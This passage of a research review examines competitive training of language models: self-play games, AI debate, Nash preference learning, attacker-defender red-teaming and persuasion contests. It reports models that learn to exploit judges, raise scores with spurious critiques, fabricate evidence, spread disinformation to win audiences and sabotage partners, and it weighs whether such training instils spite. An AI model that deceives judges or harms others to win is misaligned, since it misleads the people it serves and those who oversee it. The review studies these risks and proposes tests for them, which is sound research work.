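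But learning the format can't explain the whole gain. Training against Gemini should also have taught the model to make valid moves, but it didn't raise benchmark scores. Imitating winning games should have taught the format too, yet SPIRAL scored 4.8 points higher than imitation with Qwen3-4B-Base.

Liu and colleagues also compared SPIRAL with ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems. Training on the problems raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for the games. Training on the problems and then the games raised it to 47.9 per cent, so the games seem to add something. But a longer run on mathematics alone might have added as much, and Liu and colleagues don't report one.

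The games' one advantage in this comparison was that they needed no mathematics problems or answers. The comparison gives developers who already have good problems little reason to use games instead.

GameSmith has a similar control for its imitation stage. Li and colleagues had the same large model produce reasoning about puzzles and mathematics instead of games, then trained models on an equal amount of this text.

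| Model | Puzzles and mathematics | SPIRAL's games | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% |

Training on games gave somewhat better results for three models and much worse results for Mistral. When Li and colleagues removed the written reasoning and kept only the moves, scores fell far below those of the untrained models, to 28.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base. The gains from imitation therefore depended mainly on the larger model's reasoning rather than on the moves that won games.

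This control doesn't cover the self-play stage. To isolate the effect of competition, Li and colleagues would have to start from the same imitation-trained model and compare self-play with reinforcement learning on problems without an opponent.

Games may help even without an opponent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier project, ViGaL, in which reinforcement learning on single-player visual games improved mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work, and all of GameSmith's templates are zero-sum, so neither project tests whether models would learn as much from helping each other as from trying to win.

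Some contests reward a model for writing problems instead of playing a board or card game. In *SAGE*, a setter writes a programming or mathematics problem and predicts the answer, and a solver then tries the problem. The setter gets a positive reward only if its answer is right and the solver's is wrong. If each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the setter's chance of reward is $p(1-p)$, the same expression DeepMind used to choose evenly matched opponents for AlphaStar. This is highest when $p$ is one half, so the setter does best with problems that each of them solves about half the time.

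The setter in SAGE is rewarded directly when the solver fails, whereas a teacher wants students to learn from a hard problem. The setter gets no reward if the solver succeeds, even if the solver learned a great deal from the problem.

### Honesty and the treatment of opponents

All this work mainly measures reasoning skill. SPIRAL does not test honesty or cooperation. Its closest test is a game called Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. None of the models had trained on this game. The table shows their win rates against Gemini-2.0-Flash.

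| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 49.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 84.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, no game training | 75.5% |

These results more likely show that the models got better at following the rules and thinking before they answered than that contests taught them to deceive. Tic-tac-toe involves no hidden information or conversation, yet training on it helped almost as much as training on poker or negotiation. The win rates also don't separate success at misleading from success at finding the truth. Even a model that misleads well when a game requires it may be honest elsewhere.

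Transfer makes dispositions a more pressing concern for language models than for Go programs. AlphaGo Zero could only place a stone or pass, so a habit it learned in Go could not appear elsewhere. SPIRAL is meant to teach habits that appear outside the games. If working through cases can carry over from poker to mathematics, a habit of treating every negotiation as a contest might carry over to negotiations where both sides could gain. SPIRAL also had no penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, and such a penalty might have limited this change.

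Liu and colleagues could have looked for early signs of this, because their models wrote down their reasoning. But the 290 games they analysed were all wins at Kuhn poker, where a player can gain chips only by taking them from the opponent. Negotiation would have been more revealing, since a model that rejects the large trade in the example because player 2 would gain more is reasoning about its lead. The model's actual trades would matter too, because its written reasoning may not fully reflect what determines its choices.

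A direct test would use the same trades but tell the model that only its own points count. A model that had only learned the rules of the contest should accept the large trade. If it still chose the small or harmful one more often than it did before training, it would have learned a habit from the contest that persists even when the opponent's score doesn't matter.

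## Language models trained to win over judges, targets and audiences, 2018 to 2026

Fixed rules decide who wins the games in SPIRAL and SPAG. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a player wins only by getting three in a row. No fixed rules determine which of two summaries is better or which advertisement is more appealing, so developers who train models on these tasks ask a person or another model to choose. A model can then win by improving its answer or by making a bad answer look good.

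Suppose an honest answer wins half the time, while an answer with an invented fact wins 90 per cent of the time if the judge misses the invention and never if the judge notices it. The dishonest answer then wins more often than the honest one if the judge misses more than about 56 per cent of inventions. If the judge misses 60 per cent, the dishonest answer wins 54 per cent of the time, and training will favour it.

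### Debate as a game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using a second model to make judges harder to mislead. Two models see a question and each gives an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the models train on it through self-play.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the example above, if an opponent's objections cut the share of missed inventions from 60 to 30 per cent, a dishonest answer would win only 27 per cent of the time.

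Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers, far too many for the judge to check. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these figures is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice therefore does best by giving the true total at the start.

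If the debaters play perfectly and the judge is reliable, debates like this could settle a class of problems that computer scientists believe is far larger than what the judge could solve or check alone. But human judges are less reliable and may reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time, or 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The players used tree search instead of training. They could choose pixels but not misreport them, whereas a debater using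 language can make things up.

Irving and colleagues also worried that training might cycle between strategies. Two honest debaters could forget how to refute lies, and then lying would win again. Rewarding both players for honesty wouldn't solve this, because they could agree on the same lie. OpenAI made the rewards in Dota 2 zero-sum for a similar reason.

### Training models to win debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each wrote two speeches and saw the opponent's first before writing its second. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

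The model first imitated debates by humans and GPT-4. During self-play, it then wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns and continued the debate from both. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side, whether or not that side was correct.

For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained "consultants", which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. The consultants became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The debaters' estimated win rate against other saved versions rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

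| What the judge reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven of the nine points between the first and last rows, even though the consultants never saw each other's arguments. Debates in which each debater gave only one speech, leaving no room for refutation, produced equally accurate judgments. The ability to refute lies, which Irving and colleagues had relied on, therefore seems to have mattered little here.

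Training with an opponent may still have discouraged the model from exploiting the judge. After training, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the stories, while consultants quoted 70 per cent fewer, although this drop was barely statistically significant. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

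### Does competition expose falsehood?

Later experiments found that an opponent can protect a judge but can also mislead it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of the judge's votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was $1-r$.

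Without the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the higher peak, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

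These gains required a limit on the length of critiques, which Kenton and colleagues set at 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

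The critic's reward helps explain this, because when a solution is correct, the critic can win votes only by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem in their original design by letting both debaters defend the same answer, so neither had to lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges, which is a reason for caution about training with weak AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in Elo ratings, but all four did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

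Debate has some theoretical support. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, for questions with a suitable debate procedure, the player with the correct answer can expect a higher payoff even with limited computation. But a winning honest strategy is useful only if models learn it during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that debate research should focus on what models can learn.

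### Preferences as a game

Developers more commonly train models on human preferences without debate. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on their choices gives each answer a fixed score. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle.

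*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the problem as a game between two policies instead. Leaving aside a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the aim is to find

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The best policy is the one with the highest win rate against its most difficult opponent. Since a policy draws level with a copy of itself, this win rate is 50 per cent at best.

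The two approaches can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose people choose among three answers as follows:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | | 25% |

If people compare each pair equally often, the usual Bradley-Terry method gives B the highest score, because B beats the unpopular answer C so easily. A model that maximizes this score gives answer B, although most people prefer A to B. The game selects A, which no other answer beats. If preferences form a cycle, the best policy mixes several answers.

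*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes two kinds of opponent for training. One blends the current policy with the original model, and the other averages the parameters of past versions of the policy, an idea inspired by fictitious play. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses simple self-play and proves that the policy converges with high probability. It also identifies a possible source of instability and adds a stabilizing step to address it.

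The opponent in this game only supplies another answer. It doesn't point out mistakes as a debater would, so if people prefer flattery to accuracy, the winning policy will flatter them. A model also can't win by making its opponent's answer worse.

### Attackers and defenders

Developers also train models against each other to improve safety. An attacker tries to get a harmful answer from a defender, which tries to respond safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model learns both roles.

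When only the attacker learned, its attacks gradually settled into a few patterns, even when it started from different topics. This is probably because one trick can keep working on a defender that never learns. The attacks stayed more varied in self-play, where the defender also learned.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger system in which an attacker trains alongside several defenders. The attacker repeatedly found a strategy, then moved on to another once the defenders learned to resist it. The defenders became more robust in tests not used in training. But a defender can be vulnerable to attacks its training partner never found, as the copy of KataGo was after nine rounds of similar training.

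### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that competed for customers, votes and social media likes. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately on each task. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign statements for a candidate or two posts about a news article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, who chose between the two messages.

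One method trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred and the reasoning that led to it. The other also trained it to predict what audience members thought of both messages. The instructions required the model to stay faithful to the source material throughout.

The trained models won up to 56.3 per cent of sales contests, 54.9 per cent of elections and 57.5 per cent of contests for likes against the original models. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 choices.

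El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. They also repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The table shows relative changes, averaged over both models and both training methods.

| Content | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
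| Populist language in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | +22.1% | -5.7% |

Misrepresentation and populist language increased with both audiences, but the other results depended on which audience was choosing. Some large relative increases started from low levels. The largest, 188.6 per cent for Qwen's disinformation on social media, was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The disinformation test checked for figures that were missing from the source, so it could not show whether the model meant to deceive.

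Two of El and Zou's headline comparisons combine results from different training runs. The first pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain came from a Llama model that only imitated winning pitches, and deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent in that model. The 14.0 per cent rise came from a Llama model that also learned from the audience's thoughts. The second comparison, on elections, pairs a gain by Llama with increases in disinformation and populism by Qwen.

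### Competition or approval?

El and Zou attribute the increases to competition, but they report no control without it. In each training contest, the same model wrote both messages, without responding to either one. A company with no competitors could produce the same training data by writing two drafts and asking a focus group to choose. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of seeking the audience's approval.

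In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to fabricate evidence even without a rival. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger model played a juror, and the prosecutors were rewarded mainly for how much they increased the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When the juror was hard to persuade, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

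Some of these fabrications may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true, and the models became worse at recognizing the fabrications as training went on. Invented evidence could still earn a reward, because the reward depended on the juror's belief, whether or not the evidence was real.

The trials show that this kind of dishonesty can occur without rivalry, but not whether rivalry makes it worse. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied agents that bid against one another for contracts. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), these agents became more deceptive as they rewrote their own instructions, and won more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. But *Evolving Deception* reports that the agents usually deceived before they had evolved, so competition was not the only source of their deception.

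A control for *Moloch's Bargain* would train the same models on the audience's ratings of single messages, with the same number of examples. If dishonesty rose as much as it did in the original experiment, training for approval would be enough to explain the increase. Another version could let each model challenge the other's claims before the audience chose, as in a debate.

In El and Zou's experiment, the false claims misled the audience rather than damaging a rival. A sales pitch with a made-up claim about a product's material took customers from the other pitch only by making its own product sound better. Some campaign statements attacked opponents, but the attacks appealed to voters, so they aren't evidence of spite.

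## Does selection for winning produce a wish to harm rivals? The arguments to 2026

The debate over whether selection for winning produces hostility depends on what would happen if harming the other side brought no advantage. A campaign statement may attack a rival only because attacks win votes, and a Go program may crush its opponent only because that wins the game, so neither is evidence of what would happen in that case.

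### Four things an agent could learn

Training by win rate could instil any of four things:

- Skill at the game lets an agent beat many kinds of opponent.
- Skill against a particular opponent lets it exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The adversary that beat KataGo had this skill, although it lost to beginners.
- A habit of competing leads it to treat others as opponents whenever a situation looks like a contest, even if everyone could gain.
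- A standing preference for harm makes it want others to do badly in any situation.

All four can produce the same wins. A model with a habit of competing might refuse a good trade because the other side would gain more, yet behave well when nothing suggests a contest. The definition of spite that Macé and colleagues use covers the standing preference, vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups. It also covers a habit of competing if the agent has come to value its opponent's loss for its own sake.

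Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents will generally try to preserve them, which may make them outlast other features of an agent's behaviour. They worry especially about conflicts that harm both sides. Suppose two agents would each lose 10 points in a conflict. An agent that gives the other's points a weight of -0.5 counts the other's loss as a gain of 5, so its overall loss is only 5 and it has less reason to settle peacefully.

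### Harm as a means of winning

In the simplest argument for concern, a developer keeps whichever agent scores highest. An agent can come first by raising its own score or by lowering everyone else's. Macé and colleagues conclude that training may favour agents that value harm to others, because harm is a direct proxy for success.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws a parallel with human evolution, which plausibly favoured aggression, vengefulness and spite towards outsiders. It suggests that similar traits could spread among AI systems if developers select systems by their relative performance, or if the systems compete for a limited resource.

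This argument works only if harming rivals improves the chance of winning, the agent comes to value harm for its own sake, and that value persists outside the training game. There is good evidence only that agents learn to use harm when it increases their reward. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) examines training methods that reward one agent for another's poor results. Agents trained this way learned to sabotage others, and in some games this made them perform worse with their usual partners.

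These agents did what they were rewarded for, which doesn't show what they valued. *ROTATE* (2025), a study of training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, defines sabotage as a property of the training objective because behaviour alone doesn't reveal intent. But an agent's own goal may differ from its training objective, so the objective doesn't reveal intent either.

The effect of a selection rule also depends on the dispositions agents already have, so it can't be predicted from the rule alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Under the same procedure, populations of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini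 populations often fell below 60 per cent.

### When others can see a preference

One argument from economics does not depend on relative performance. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) consider players whose preferences differ from their actual payoffs because they are, for example, altruistic, spiteful or overconfident. Players with higher actual payoffs become more common over time. In almost every game in the paper, some distortion of preferences raises a player's actual payoff, so selection does not eliminate everyone who pursues something else.

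Let $\pi_i$ be player $i$'s actual payoff, $x_i$ and $x_j$ the two players' choices in equilibrium, and $\theta$ the size of the distortion in player $i$'s preferences. A small distortion changes the payoff at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x_j}\frac{dx_j}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the effect of the player's own change in behaviour. It is zero at $\theta = 0$ because the player is already maximizing its payoff, so a slight deviation barely changes that payoff. The second term is the effect of the opponent's response. It is usually not zero, so a small distortion in one direction or the other raises the player's payoff.

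Distorting a player's goal toward spite can raise its own payoff. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. Firm 1 may want either the highest profit or the largest profit lead over its rival.

| Firm 1 wants | Firm 2 wants | Does Firm 2 know what Firm 1 wants? | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | Yes | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
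| A lead | Profit | Yes | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| A lead | Profit | No, it expects 4 | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| A lead | A lead | Yes | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

A firm that wants the largest lead produces 6 whatever its rival does. If the rival knows this, its best response is to cut its output to 3, and the spiteful firm then earns more than it would by pursuing profit. Macé and colleagues describe such spite as a commitment device, because others give way when they believe the agent will accept large losses in a conflict.

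The advantage disappears if the rival doesn't know about the distorted preferences. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which plain payoff maximization is stable when preferences are completely unobservable. But they also give an example in which distorted preferences survive when players observe them with some error.

Their result also doesn't show that spite helps in general. In games where a little spite helps, a little altruism hurts, and in other games the reverse is true. Spite tends to help in games like Chicken, where one player's boldness makes caution the other's best response. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Macé and colleagues suggest removing such games from training.

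In a strictly zero-sum game between two players, spite brings no advantage of this kind. A spiteful player ranks all moves in the same order as a selfish one, so an opponent that discovers the spite has no reason to play differently.

Plain self-play in other games is also a poor setting for this mechanism, because any change that makes one side spiteful makes the other spiteful too, as in the last row of the table. A league of agents that keep learning is a better setting, because opponents can adapt to an agent's behaviour without observing its preferences. But an ordinary reinforcement learning update uses the results of games already played, so any benefit from opponents' later concessions would have to act through selection over a longer period.

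This argument also limits what developers can achieve by selecting on absolute performance. Doing so removes the advantage that Schaffer found in pulling down the average of a small population, but not the advantage of intimidating others, because the spiteful firm in the second row earns more in absolute terms.

### Revenge without a purpose

Agents could also learn spite from people. Macé and colleagues note that a wish to harm everyone is rare in humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is very common. People in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again, when it can't deter anything. A model that imitates such people may learn to value revenge. Training on contests would not be the source of that preference, but it could reinforce it if retaliation helped the model win.

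Training may also fail to correct excessive punishment. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If neither betrays the other, neither ever punishes. An agent that would punish for one turn then earns the same reward as one that would punish for a thousand, provided that either threat is enough to deter betrayal. The harsher policy can survive training and appear only when a new partner makes a mistake.

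This requires a repeated game in which the players can cooperate. It gives little reason to worry about Go, where players have no cooperation to betray, and more reason to examine how agents learn to negotiate or share resources.

### Other goals that fit the same wins

A network might learn the goal "win this game" instead of a wish to harm. Both goals fit every victory equally well, but "win this game" seems simpler, because the agent only needs to track how well others are doing when that affects the result. This is a plausible but unmeasured guess about what networks find easy to learn. Macé and colleagues say they would reconsider their approach if networks trained extensively in games of mixed interests did not learn goals that depend on others' satisfaction or frustration. They also point out that simplicity could favour spite in some cases, since "punish wrongdoers" may be easier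 to learn than working out when punishment is useful.

Self-play gives another reason to doubt that selection for winning produces a wish to harm rivals. The opponent is a copy of the agent and loses nothing lasting when the game ends, so the agent never experiences success alongside a rival's long-term ruin. But an agent could still learn to value its opponents' setbacks within the game. The Capture the Flag agents received a reward for tagging opponents, who then returned to their base, so an agent could satisfy a liking for tagging without anyone suffering permanently.

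An agent rewarded for winning does not necessarily adopt winning as its goal. Researchers call one form of this goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which an agent acts incompetently in a new situation. An agent with a misgeneralised goal instead competently pursues something its developers didn't intend. The fighting-game agents that kept waiting for a motionless opponent may have been incompetent in an unfamiliar situation, so their behaviour is weak evidence about any goal.

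*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates the problem in simple video games. In one, the coin the agent had to collect was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully to the end and ignored it. Until then, reaching the end and getting the coin had earned the same reward. More varied training levels reduced the problem because the two goals no longer always led to the same place.

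Harming the opponent and winning are just as hard to separate in a zero-sum game. The work on misgeneralisation is therefore only partly reassuring. It shows that an agent rewarded for winning may care about something other than winning, which could be harmless or harmful.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur under approximate training on average score but not under approximate training on worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable result. Suppose pursuing harm and pursuing victory call for different moves in one training game out of 1,000, and an agent that pursues harm loses 1 point in that game. Its average score falls by only 0.001, so training on the average may leave the wrong goal in place. Training to minimize worst-case regret would target the full point. In the paper's grid-world experiments,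 existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

### A habit or a general preference?

An agent's record of wins is as consistent with a habit of competing as with a standing preference. Experiments suggest that language models' social behaviour can depend heavily on superficial cues. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the prisoner's dilemma. When the actions were named Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated nearly every time, whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square, all four models switched to an inconsistent mixture of the two.

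Those models were not trained by playing to win, but if competitive training works similarly, it might produce hostility triggered by words such as "opponent" or "score". Such a habit would be less general than a standing preference, but it could still cause harm in real negotiations, where those words are often used.

Skill at competing doesn't seem to determine how cooperative a model is. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were similar in competitive play and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Their training differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of contests. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) comes closer to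 isolating it. It reports that reinforcement learning on games such as Avalon, in which players hide their loyalties, changed models' social behaviour in ways that depended on the reward.

There is also evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that models trained to give bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Training on good advice in the same fields had no such effect. The finding makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a competitive habit could spread, although winning a fair game, unlike giving bad advice, isn't harmful in itself.

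The broad effects may also be avoidable. In one experiment in the same study, 200 examples of harmless training data fully suppressed them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so developers could avoid much of the damage by stopping training earlier. If competitive training works the same way, its effects on a model's character may depend on how long it continues after the model has learned the game.

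### What would strengthen the pressure

The case for concern is stronger when both players can gain or lose but the developer scores them by the difference between their points. An agent then benefits from giving up a point if its rival loses more as a result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises this problem for tournaments based on games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The organisers want to find strategies that cooperate well, but a prize for finishing first can reward entrants for lowering others' scores.

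The incentive to harm a rival also depends on how much damage an agent can do for each point it gives up. If an action takes $c$ points from the agent and $h$ from its rival, an agent that gives the rival's points a negative weight $w$ gains from it when $|w|h > c$. With Schaffer's weight of $-1/(N-1)$, an agent gains from giving up 1 point to destroy 5 only in populations of fewer than six, but it gains from giving up 1 to destroy 50 in populations of up to 50. With fewer competitors, an action therefore needs to do less damage per point given up to benefit the agent.

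Being able to harm rivals easily may not be enough to make agents do it. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a supply of energy, which the models spent by generating text and replenished by answering questions. A model that ran out stopped working unless another donated some. In one version, the models could sabotage one another using little energy. They rarely did so, even when instructed to maximize their own energy, though some gave others self-serving advice. Their goal was an absolute amount of energy, so harming a rival didn't directly help. Repeating the experiment with an instruction to finish with the most energy would test whether relative scoring leads to more sabotage.

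*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) studied excessive competitiveness among language models in debates and found that increasing the group from four to ten models did not significantly change it. This doesn't contradict Schaffer's result, which concerns selection over generations. The debating models were reacting to pressure within a single contest, and may have responded to its competitive framing regardless of the number of rivals.

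Repeated play against identifiable rivals makes grudges and reputations possible, but it can also encourage restraint. In Affonso's repeated games, the newest Google models always cooperated while the other player could punish them and always defected once it could not. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round. A developer who sees only games with lasting rivals could mistake cooperation that depends on the threat of punishment for a general concern for others.

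### An experiment to tell them apart

To separate the four possibilities, a researcher could let a trained agent harm an opponent, at a loss to itself, after the game's result is final. The money-burning game, which Zizzo and Oswald introduced in 2001, is a precedent from research on people. Participants can spend their own money to reduce someone else's. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes a version in which each token spent destroyed five of another person's, with no financial benefit to anyone.

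For an AI experiment, the researcher would train two copies of the same model on the same trading game, rewarding one for finishing ahead and the other for its own points. Training should continue until both play about equally well, since otherwise differences in skill could explain the results. Several runs of each kind would show how much the outcome varies by chance.

The offer has to require each copy to give up something that its training made valuable. Spare points would not work for the copy trained to win, because its reward never depended on them. The researcher could instead let the model give up some of its starting resources in its next game, against a stranger, in return for its last opponent starting a different game with fewer resources. Giving up those resources would lower both the model's expected score and its chance of winning, and harming the last opponent could not raise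 either.

If a model is offered the chance to harm an opponent at a loss to itself, the opponent must not learn who accepted, and the two must never meet again. Otherwise the model might be punishing bad behaviour to deter it, which Macé and colleagues think agents should sometimes do. A second offer, with the same loss but no harm to anyone, would identify models that accept because they misunderstand the choice.

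The researcher would then make the same offers in a setting with no scores, ranks or opponents. The four possibilities predict different results:

| What the model learned | Play against new opponents | Pays to harm after a contest | Pays to harm in a neutral setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at the game | Good | No | No |
| Skill against a particular opponent | Poor | No | No |
| Habit of competing | Good or poor | Yes | No |
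| Standing preference for harm | Good or poor | Yes | Yes |

Varying how many points a model must give up to destroy its opponent's points would show how strong the preference is. A model that weighs its own losses against its opponent's should give up one point to destroy five only if it gives the opponent's points a weight below -0.2. If it destroys points just as often however many it must give up, it may be following a habit without weighing the consequences. The control is equally important, because if the copy trained on its own points destroys its opponent's as often, the tendency probably came from the original model or from something that both kinds of training share. El and Zou's experiment on competing for audiences lacked such a control.

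No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* listed the question of whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict as largely unanswered in 2025. Perhaps the closest experiment is in *neuralFOMO* (2025), where Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues asked eight existing language models to divide points with another model. In one set of options, the chooser and the other model would respectively get 5 and 7 points, 4 and 1, 2 and -2, or -1 and -6. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes accepted a loss to penalise the other model, while Mistral Small 3.2 consistently cooperated. But the researchers did not train any of the models on contests, and they told each model whether it was ahead or behind in a 100-point evaluation, so a model could reasonably have concluded that its lead was what counted.
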